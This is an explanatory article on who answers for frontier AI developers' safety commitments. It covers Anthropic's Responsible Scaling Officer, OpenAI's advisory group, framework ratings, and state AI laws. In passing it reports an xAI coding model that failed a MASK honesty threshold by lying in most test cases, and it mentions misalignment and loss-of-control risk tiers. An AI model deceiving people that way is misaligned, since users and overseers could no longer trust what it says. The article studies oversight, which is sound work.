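# Named officers accountable for safety commitments at frontier AI developers

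## What is an accountability officer, and what problem is the post meant to solve?

An accountability officer is one named person who must make sure that a company keeps its safety commitments, and who answers for it when the company does not. Large banks have a similar role, the chief risk officer, an executive who oversees risk across the firm. The closest role at a company that builds AI is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for implementing that company's safety framework.

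Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. Some of the abilities that make these models useful could also help a person make a biological weapon or attack the computers that run public infrastructure. Developers have responded by publishing safety frameworks, which set out how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts eleven other companies that have since published their own.

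METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm and the developer must add protections. Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. All twelve address accountability, but their approaches vary widely. Anthropic maintains a dedicated post, while xAI refers to designating "risk owners".

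These documents contain safety commitments, which are specific promises such as testing a model before release or publishing the results. Much of a typical framework describes how the company thinks about risk. Unlike those descriptions, a commitment can be broken, so it needs someone to look after it.

The pledge to put people in charge of this work dates from the AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government's release on its joint announcement with South Korea, listed "accountable governance structures" among the companies' promises. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered commitments. In the first five, the companies undertake to assess risks, set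 thresholds for intolerable risk, explain their protections, decide in advance what to do if a model crosses a threshold, and keep investing in their ability to do all this. In the extreme case, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all. In the sixth, they undertake to adhere to the first five, including by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so".

That promise does not require a company to have a single accountable officer or to give anyone the power to stop anything, and a company could arguably keep it with an organisation chart and a budget line. It was also voluntary. Four more companies signed later, but in late 2025 METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still showed six signatories without a published framework. Legislators have since built on the frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling,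 Murray and colleagues, 2025) observes that new laws increasingly treat them as external accountability mechanisms. A broken commitment can now be a legal matter as well as an embarrassment, so it is more important to know who inside the company was supposed to keep it.

### The problem of many hands

In February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. Google had committed in its framework to run evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The new Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older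 Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run additional evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that people had been using a new model for seven days while Google pointed to its predecessor's evaluation.

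The inference may be wrong, and Google may have run every test it had promised. But suppose it missed one. Who missed it? The evaluators test the models that colleagues send them, and perhaps nobody sent this one. The product team thought it was shipping an update. The executive who approved the launch saw a finished evaluation in the file and had no reason to ask which version it covered. A lawyer decided the word "material" left some room for interpretation. These people are hypothetical, but any large release has someone like each of them. Each can give a reasonable explanation of what they did even though the company broke its promise.

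Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson 2014, first published in 1980) describes the problem in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The two usual responses are hierarchical, which blames whoever is at the top, and collective, which blames the organisation as a whole. Thompson argues that both distort the idea of responsibility. The person at the top may have known nothing about the decision, and if everyone is blamed, no one in particular has to do anything differently. Thompson prefers personal responsibility, which depends roughly on whether a person's act or omission contributed to the outcome (the causal test) and whether the person knew enough, and had enough freedom, to act otherwise (the volitional test).

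Machine learning makes both tests harder to apply. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) describes the stages of a model's development, from formulating the problem to monitoring after release. Partway through, a group of developers trains the model many times with different settings, compares the results and selects a "best" version by some numerical measure. It may then take some work to answer even a simple question, such as which version the safety team tested.

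Other recent disputes have involved OpenAI and xAI, and they have something in common with the Google case.

- OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex, which it also released in February 2026, as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics thought this triggered a promise of extra safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous". As Fortune (2026) reported, the company held that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, and that this one could not, judging by indirect tests and the opinion of internal experts.
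- xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. About a week later it released a coding model with a score of 71.9%, on the grounds that the threshold did not apply to a model for coding. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported the release as a plain violation.
- In May 2026 OpenAI undertook to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, one of them loss of control. By mid-September it had published no tiers for three releases, including GPT-6 Astra, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had assessed the later models under a different framework of its own and said it was "confident" that it had complied with the law.

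In the first two disputes, and in Google's, the company argued that the rule did not apply to the model in question. The public does not know who decided this, or whether that person was also responsible for releasing the model on time. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such questions before a model ships, so in practice the company's own interpretation of its promise is final.

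When many people share responsibility, they can also pass along a false belief. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports sworn testimony by Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer. She testified that Sam Altman, the chief executive, told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that this was untrue. AI Directory, a much weaker source, adds that the general counsel's account differed from Altman's and that Murati had the review done anyway. If so, the review happened because one executive chose to check what she had been told. Checking such claims would be part of an accountability officer's job.

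### Four jobs and three lines

Being "responsible for safety" can mean at least four different jobs. The first is doing the safety work: running the evaluations, building the filters that refuse dangerous requests, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The second is owning the risk, which means deciding that it is acceptable and bearing the consequences of that decision. The owner is normally an executive who also wants the product to succeed. The third is challenging the owner by asking whether the tests were hard enough and whether the conclusion follows from them. The fourth is checking both the owner and the challenger, with enough independence to report that neither is doing their job properly.

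Companies in other industries use the three lines model to divide responsibility for risk. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains how the model applies to AI. The people in the first line both provide the product and are ultimately responsible for managing its risks. The second line gives them expertise and support, but also monitors and challenges them. The third line is internal audit, which takes no direct part in core operations, is organisationally independent of senior management, and reports to the board of directors, usually through the audit committee. Outside auditors and regulators are even further removed from the company's operations.

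Most listed companies have adopted the model, and it is especially popular in finance. Schuett acknowledges that it has critics. He notes that internal audit, the third line, adds friction, can be captured by senior managers, and helps only if the auditors can recognise bad practices. This last limit may be more serious in AI than in banking, because the people who understand a test for dangerous capabilities well enough to challenge it will often be the people who designed it.

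The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI divides the work in a similar way. According to METR, companies that sign it must define who owns the severe risks, who supports and monitors the owners, who gives assurance that the arrangements are adequate, and who oversees the whole process. They then spread these responsibilities across the board, executives, operational teams and any auditors.

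An accountability officer seems to belong in the second line, as the person who challenges, but can easily move out of that role. An officer who designs the tests is doing first-line work and will later have to judge it. If a release requires the officer's signature, the officer shares ownership of the risk, and someone else has to do the challenging. Giving the officer more power over a decision makes the officer less independent of it, and no job description fully removes that tension.

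### What to ask about any such post

Two officers with the same title can have very different jobs. Eight features allow a comparison.

- Duties are the tasks that the company gives the post in writing, such as ruling on whether an updated model needs fresh tests.
- Stop authority is the power to block or delay the training, internal use or release of a model. The officer may hold it alone or through joint approval, a rule under which a decision goes ahead only if two named people both agree.
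- Access to information is the right to see test results early and in full, and to question the staff who produced them, without going through the executive whose project is under review.
- The budget decides how many staff, how much computing time and which outside experts the officer can call on without asking permission from the people they oversee.
- The reporting line runs to whoever receives the officer's reports and judges their performance, whether that is the chief executive, the board or both.
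- Appointment and removal concern who chooses the officer, who can dismiss them, and whether anyone has to give reasons.
- Succession settles who holds the powers when the officer resigns, falls ill or has to stand aside because of a conflict of interest.
- Personal liability is what the officer stands to lose for failing in the post, from a bonus to a fine or a ban from the industry. It depends partly on indemnification, a company's promise to pay its officers' legal costs or penalties.

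The frameworks that METR compared show that a developer can have some of these without the others. Magic, a company that builds coding models, promised to appoint a staff member who would report to the board every quarter on how the policy was going. That creates a duty and a good reporting line, but a duty to report does not include the authority to stop a release. Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision on whether a product is safe, secure and ready for customers to the chief scientist, who can therefore stop a release but also has another executive role. NVIDIA describes separate risk teams with the authority to intervene in development timelines and launch decisions, but no single named person holds that authority.

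Some of these features matter more than others for making one person fairly answerable. Under Thompson's two tests, an officer has a good excuse for a bad release if they had no authority to stop it, and so contributed little to it, or had no access to information, and so did not know enough to prevent it. The reporting line matters because accountability, as Bovens (2005) describes it, is a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor feels obliged to inform the forum about its conduct and, particularly after a failure, to justify it. Calling an officer accountable therefore means little until the company has decided whom they answer to. An officer whose only forum is the chief executive answers to a person who may have wanted the release more than anyone.

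### One name

Naming one officer makes someone accountable for a safety commitment before anything goes wrong. Staff know whom to tell when they think a test has been skipped. When the wording of a commitment is unclear, the officer has to decide what it means and record the reasons in a signed document, so a later inquiry doesn't have to start from conflicting memories of a meeting. This should also change behaviour beforehand, because an officer who will have to explain a missing evaluation has good reason to ask about it a week before the launch, when there is still time to run it. The other people involved remain responsible for their own part, which may be easier to see if the officer can trace who decided what.

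The main worry is that a company will name an officer without changing how it behaves. When Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came to light in 2015, its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, quickly resigned, accepting responsibility while denying any wrongdoing. Quartz's *When a company does something wrong* asked whether it was fair for one man to take all the blame. Such a resignation can end the search for the people who made the decisions. Colleagues may also care less about a commitment once it is officially someone else's responsibility. And the officer is an employee, under the same commercial pressure as everyone else. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher recounts, though Karnofsky did not believe that the company had made unreasonable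 calls as a result. An officer too weak to resist such pressure would take the blame for other people's choices. Even if the officer did resist, the company might rewrite the commitment, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause.

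## Who answers for safety commitments at the leading AI developers today?

Anthropic is the only leading developer whose safety framework establishes a dedicated accountability officer. At OpenAI, an internal group advises on major releases and the chief executive decides. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon explain in some detail how they decide whether to release a model, while xAI does so only vaguely. None of these five clearly makes one person responsible for ensuring that the company keeps its safety commitments.

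### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in its first policy, and Williams and Freund note that it repeated the promise in every version up to 2.2. The post survives in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and is the current one. The company lists six duties for the post:

- proposing updates to the policy as needed;
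- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, based on the company's risk assessments;
- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
- overseeing implementation, including whether the work gets enough resources;
- receiving and addressing reports that the company may have broken the policy;
- making judgment calls about what the policy means and how it applies.

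The duty to interpret the policy matters because most of the recent disputes have been about interpretation. When Google argued that its updated Deep Think needed no new evaluation, outsiders could not tell who had interpreted the framework that way. At Anthropic, it would be the RSO. The company does not promise to publish such rulings, so outsiders might still not learn the reasons, but staff would know whom to ask. Reviewing contracts is useful because a sales team could promise a model to a partner months before anyone has tested it, and a delay would then break a contract as well as disappoint a customer.

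The RSO's most important power is over Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. The company publishes one every three to six months. Its experts draft the report, and colleagues check it for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and comments then go for approval to the chief executive and the RSO, who make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board.

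On a plain reading, this joint approval gives both the chief executive and the RSO a veto. If the RSO thinks the tests were too weak, the chief executive cannot approve the report alone. Anthropic does not explain how they would resolve such a disagreement. The board could presumably settle it, or the two could argue until one gave way. The chief executive might also look for a more agreeable officer, which the policy does not prohibit.

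Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to release a model. This is Anthropic's term for arguing that its own release would add little to the danger. For example, Anthropic might have a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, with safeguards it considers too weak. It could still argue for release if a rival had already released an equally capable model with even weaker safeguards. Requiring higher approval seems right, because competition is the strongest temptation for a company to accept a risk it would otherwise refuse. But the policy does not specify who judges how large a role the argument played. That judgment would probably fall to the chief executive and the RSO, who lose the final say if they call the role a major one.

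The Trust selects members of Anthropic's board and advises the company on its public mission, according to Anthropic's announcement of a new trustee. Since April this year, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and has had to approve the choice of reviewers, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). It is unclear how much protection this offers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which examines the company's filing to sell shares to the public, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz describes the Trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

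The RSO can also trigger an outside review without anyone's agreement, but only when a Risk Report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not properly judge the conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide that the cuts are that extensive, and Anthropic must then commission a full review.

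Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release. If a model launched between reports is significantly more capable than its predecessors, the company must publish a separate analysis of its risks. The approval procedure for Risk Reports does not expressly extend to these shorter analyses. The RSO's general duty to approve "relevant" deployment decisions should cover the gap, but Anthropic does not define "relevant". The company must also decide whether an update is a significant advance, the same judgment that caused trouble for Google.

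*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This fits the policy, since Anthropic keeps the right to pause whenever it sees fit, and under joint approval one refusal is enough to stop a release. However, the pause does not test the RSO's authority, because the chief executive, who is the person most likely to resist a pause, announced it himself. Similarly, Anthropic's IPO filing shows who can pause a release, but Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, thinks investors should test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

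### The same officer under a different policy

The wording of the role has barely changed since 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes two of the duties from version 2.2 of the policy. The first was "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions". Version 3.4 replaces "training" with "development", which is probably broader, since it can include work after the main training run. The second duty, overseeing implementation and the allocation of sufficient resources, is practically the same.

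The policy the officer implements has changed far more. Under version 2.2, Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place. An RSO who wanted to stop a release could point to a threshold, a missing safeguard and a consequence the company had already accepted. In version 3, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it hopes to promote but does not promise to follow alone. It has also moved many of its plans into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

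EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) gives a recent example. In a roadmap dated 19 October, Anthropic said it would produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January 2027. If the framework arrived in March, Anthropic would have missed a goal and would have to admit this in a later Risk Report, but its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) would not have a broken commitment to answer for.

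Anthropic still has some firm commitments, including the schedule for Risk Reports and two conditional promises to delay. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model, it will hold back until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will hold back until its own protections are at least as good. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met. The RSO now has more room for judgment and fewer fixed rules to cite. This probably makes it harder to resist a determined chief executive, because it is easier to tell a superior that the company has promised to stop than to argue that stopping seems wise on balance.

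Precise commitments also make small failures visible. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of its shortfalls during the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems plausible, and extended the interval between evaluations to six months. Few companies volunteer such a list, but Anthropic answered for the lapses as a company and did not explain what part its Responsible Scaling Officer had played in the delays or in finding them.

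### Complaints, including complaints about the officer

Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report from options that include the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. The company promises to investigate promptly, record its findings, correct confirmed breaches and protect whoever reported them from retaliation. It updates the board every quarter on these reports, including those it could not substantiate. It must promptly notify the board of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and it may also tell the public.

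Under Anthropic's policy, when a report concerns the conduct of the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), at least one recipient must be a board member. The rule is necessary because the RSO approves the decisions that staff are likely to complain about. An engineer who thinks the RSO accepted thin evidence for a release may not trust another executive with the complaint, particularly one who works for the chief executive who also approved the release. The rule gets the complaint to a board member, but Anthropic does not promise in the policy that the RSO will stay out of the investigation or that the board member will lead it.

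A separate Anthropic policy covers reporting and retaliation in more detail. The company issued a new version to staff in February 2026 and published it in March. The new version added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option may prove more useful, since an employee who notices a missing test will often be unsure whether it breaks a rule and may hesitate to accuse anyone.

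The company also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewers could find that the RSO never approved a Risk Report, but they would not judge whether the officer was right to approve one.

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could cause severe harm through biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews two reports for each release within the framework's scope, one on what the model can do and one on the safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones.

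The advisory group's recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the company defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. It can also decide without the group's participation. OpenAI writes that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so the advisers cannot stop a release or delay one by withholding their advice.

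The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board of directors oversees them. It can see the company's processes, review decisions, and demand reports from Leadership. The framework gives the board, rather than the committee, the power to reverse a decision or order a different course where necessary. It does not commit OpenAI to telling the committee about each release in advance, so directors who relied on the framework alone might have to reverse a decision after the public had begun using the model.

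OpenAI's arrangement makes responsibility clearer than Anthropic's because a release doesn't need a second approval. If OpenAI releases a dangerous model, the chief executive answers for it, or whoever the chief executive delegated the decision to. But the chief executive also answers for revenue and for staying ahead of competitors, and the people who are supposed to challenge the decision depend on the person making it. Leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms, chooses the chair and decides whether to reappoint anyone. A member who opposed a profitable launch could be off the group within a year. That need not be because of their advice, since OpenAI wants fresh perspectives and expects the chair to rotate, but the possibility might discourage a cautious member from objecting.

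OpenAI makes the advisory group and the leader of the safety organisation jointly responsible for overseeing adherence to the framework. This comes closest to an accountability officer's job, but a committee and an executive share it. Employees can report suspected violations under a company-wide policy on raising concerns, and OpenAI promises to investigate. The framework has no special route for complaints about a member of the group or about the chief executive.

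### Legal entities and job titles

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. One chapter assigns responsibility for managing risk to two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the models in the European Union, is responsible for following the EU's Code of Practice. The Irish company's directors also oversee systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the European rules cover.

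Naming a legal entity tells a regulator whom to contact or fine, but not which person an employee should approach about a missing test. For that, a reader has to turn to the job titles in a passage about updating the document. Those who may propose an update are the Safety Advisory Group, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department manages the process, and the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board oversee material changes.

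OpenAI has a chief compliance officer, a senior employee who in most companies oversees adherence to laws and internal policies. The officer's only stated role in this framework, shared with six others, is to suggest amendments. The officer may well do more in practice, because OpenAI mentions "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" of whether its risk managers are following the framework, but it doesn't say which post is responsible for them.

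The same is true of release decisions. If the remaining risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but the sentence does not name an approver. For details of how it governs deployment, the company refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework*, and so to the chief executive. The recent dispute over the missing risk tiers for GPT-6 Astra shows why this could matter. The document in which OpenAI promised the tiers does not give the name or title of the employee who should have made sure they were published.

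### How the other developers compare

Much of the information about the remaining companies comes from ratings by Stelling and colleagues. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a company could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). A score of 25% means the company addressed the matter partially and with few details, and 75% means it addressed the matter well and in substantial detail. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

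One criterion is whether the company has an executive risk officer. The table shows each company's score on that criterion, the nearest equivalent role in its framework, and its overall governance score.

| Company | Nearest equivalent | Executive risk officer | Governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | 75% | 49% |
| G42 | Several related roles, including a Chief Responsible AI Officer | 25% | 38% |
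| Microsoft | Chief Responsible AI Officer | 25% | 25% |
| Cohere | Chief scientist, by delegation from the chief executive | 25% | 7% |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | 0% | 35% |
| NVIDIA | Risk management teams | 0% | 23% |
| Amazon | None credited | 0% | 21% |
| Naver | Future AI Center, an advisory body | 0% | 18% |
| xAI | "Risk owners" | 0% | 16% |
| Meta | A leadership team | 0% | 15% |
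| Google DeepMind | None credited | 0% | 12% |
| Magic | Staff member who reports to the board | 0% | 10% |

The raters looked only at the companies' frameworks, and they gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". A company with a powerful safety executive would get zero if its framework never mentioned that person. The scores can also overstate what a company does. The raters give the example of xAI, which promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. They rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so its scores do not reflect the February 2026 rewrite. The raters disclose that SaferAI, where they did this work, had helped G42 write its framework.

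Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether a model can go ahead, but eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer. Most developers, then, have described how they approve releases, but far fewer have described anyone whose day-to-day job is to notice when a promised test has not happened.

Microsoft comes closest after Anthropic, at least among the largest companies. It has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but Stelling and colleagues found the role's responsibilities unclear. They gave Microsoft 75% on risk ownership, because it delegates authority over risks to designated senior executives, and 50% on internal audit. Both were the highest scores in their categories. On paper, Microsoft therefore has executives who own the risks and some form of internal audit to check them, but it is harder to tell who challenges those executives in between.

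xAI's "risk owners" sound similar, but the raters gave the company only 25% for ownership because it provides so few details. The idea also has a limit that more detail would not remove. The owner of a risk looks after one danger, such as cyberattacks, and might do so very well without ever learning that the company had broken a promise about something else. When xAI released a coding model that had failed its honesty threshold, someone needed to decide whether that threshold applied to coding models, and it is not obvious which owner that would have been. xAI is equally noncommittal about stopping. It writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances, and the raters gave it 10% for its account of how it makes release decisions.

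Meta and Amazon scored much higher there, with 75% each, because they explain who decides and on what grounds. Neither company's framework includes an executive risk officer. For a management risk committee, Meta received 25% because it mentions a leadership team, and Amazon received 10%.

Google DeepMind scored 12% for governance, the third-lowest score, which is surprising for a company with so much safety research. The raters point to its frequent use of optional wording, such as a promise that its protections "may be updated if deemed necessary", which doesn't specify who decides. Other rating projects, which also count research and published evaluations, put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. The company may well have capable people doing this work and have chosen not to write down who they are, but a customer or regulator would still struggle to find the person responsible.

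### Does the RSO decide or challenge?

Stelling and colleagues were also unsure whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer belonged to the first of the three lines, which owns the risks, or to the second, which challenges the owners.

Version 3.4 doesn't resolve the question, but if anything it strengthens the case for the first line, because the RSO shares the final decision on development and deployment plans. Yet the RSO also reviews contracts and receives complaints, which is second-line work, and the combination is awkward. For example, if the RSO approves a Risk Report in June and an employee reports in July that one of the evaluations behind it was faulty, the officer may be handling a complaint about his or her own decision, even if the employee never mentions the officer's conduct.

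Other Anthropic employees criticise each draft Risk Report, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive their comments with the final version. At least 200 employees receive the complete report, although until July all staff with regular clearance did. None of these employees can block a decision, but a Responsible Scaling Officer who ignored a serious objection would know that the directors could read it.

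Companies can ignore advisers, which is also a good reason to give the officer a share in the decision. OpenAI's group scored 90% as an advisory committee, while Anthropic, which has no standing committee of that kind, scored 10%. But OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the group. Anthropic has given its officer a veto, which makes the officer somewhat less independent. OpenAI's advisers are more independent because they have no part in the final decision, but they would be more independent still if the decision-maker did not also appoint them.

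### What the companies leave out

Anthropic publishes the duties of its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and the decisions that need the officer's approval. It says much less about what would let the officer use these powers against a colleague's wishes. The company does not state in its policy who appoints the RSO, who can dismiss them, whether the board must agree, or who manages them. The RSO oversees whether safety work has sufficient resources, which is different from having a budget, and no clause gives the officer the right to see raw test results early or to question the staff who produced them. Anthropic also does not say whether the RSO can hold another executive job or who takes over if the post falls vacant.

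OpenAI is more open about appointments, partly because its arrangement is simple. Leadership chooses the advisers and decides what resources the work receives. If the chief executive has a conflict of interest, the only remedies in either of the company's frameworks are that the chief executive can designate someone else and the board can intervene.

Neither company explains what happens to the person responsible when it breaks a commitment. Both promise "appropriate and proportional corrective action", but neither mentions pay, dismissal or any other personal consequence. They also don't say whether they indemnify their officers, so the public cannot tell who would pay an officer's legal costs or penalties.

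Some of these terms may exist in employment contracts or board resolutions, and a company could have sensible reasons for keeping a contract private. But private terms can change without anyone outside the company noticing. Although Anthropic must publish every new version of its policy and record the differences, it could replace the RSO or make the officer report to the head of sales without changing the policy.

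## Do AI laws require a named person to be responsible?

No law in force requires a frontier AI developer to name the person responsible for its safety commitments. California, the only American state whose frontier AI law has taken effect, makes large developers describe their internal governance but lets them decide who does what. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, does the same, and Illinois's probably will too. The European Union's code goes further but is voluntary. A bill before Congress would have outside auditors check how a developer has empowered its responsible senior staff, but it would not require the developer to appoint any.

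Legislators in California and New York did once write such a duty into their bills, and New York's governor signed it.

### The signature in California's vetoed bill

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It covered models that took more than $100 million of computing power to train, and some modified versions of them. The developer of such a model would have had to write a safety and security protocol, much like today's safety frameworks, and ensure staff followed it, including by "designating senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". An outside auditor would have assessed the developer's "designation and empowerment" of these personnel every year. Empowerment matters because a company can designate someone without giving them any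 authority. The bill did not list the powers these personnel needed, so the auditor would have had to judge whether they had enough.

The developer would also have sent the state's attorney general a yearly statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. This is a certification, a signed statement by a named person that a report is accurate or a control works. The officer would have had to describe how they verified compliance, which documents they reviewed, what testing supported the statement and which outsiders they relied on. An officer who had read only a summary from the launch team would have had to say so or mislead the attorney general.

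The choice of signatory was less convincing, because a chief technology officer often runs the teams that build the model and would have been certifying their own work. A dedicated accountability officer who ranked below the chief technology officer could not have signed.

The statement might also have come too late for some disputed updates. The bill required a developer to submit its first statement within 30 days of a model's release, but did not require another for a modified version unless the modification was large enough to create a new covered model. If the bill had been law when Google released its updated Deep Think, the company's argument that the product ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro could have mattered here too.

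SB 1047 placed the main penalties on the developer and set no separate penalty for the officer who signed. For a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

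Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the earlier bill as stricter. The duty to designate senior personnel and the signed statement were among the requirements SB 53 dropped. Large developers must instead publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risk and, in ZwillGen's summary, "institute internal governance controls". A company can explain those controls by describing a committee or, like OpenAI, by pointing to a legal entity.

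### New York adopts the duty and drops it

New York's bill began with almost the same wording as SB 1047. As introduced in March 2025, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Legislature, 2025) required a large developer's protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. It also required an outside auditor to assess each year how well the company had empowered them. The legislature later cut the audit but kept the designation, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025 (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025).

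About three months later, New York also dropped the duty to designate responsible people. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that replaced the whole article. The new article requires a large developer to describe how it handles ten matters, including "instituting internal governance practices" to make sure that it carries out the rest. It does not mention senior personnel, and it omits the earlier ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The December version was due to take effect 90 days after signature, around 19 March, so the duty to designate responsible people may have been in force briefly.

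The legislators aimed to match California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that this could make compliance easier for developers that work in several states. That is a reason to have one set of rules, but not a reason to drop the named officer. Before the amendment, DLA Piper (2025) thought New York's protocol and California's framework were close enough that a company could adapt the content of one for the other. Keeping the duty would therefore have added little work for developers, who would have needed only to write an extra paragraph and appoint an officer.

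The final Act does require a large developer to name three points of contact to the state from 1 January 2027, the first of whom is responsible for receiving official inquiries. The new office in the Department of Financial Services that enforces the Act will publish a list of developers but leave out the contacts. A junior lawyer could do this job, because the contact has to pass on the regulator's questions but doesn't have to know whether a promised test took place.

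### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It is the third state law of this kind and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Act as largely modelled on the laws in California and New York.

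The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared a federal draft from June 2026 with the three state laws and found that their rules for safety frameworks, including those on internal governance, were very similar. The draft therefore probably leaves the choice of responsible people to the company, as the state laws do.

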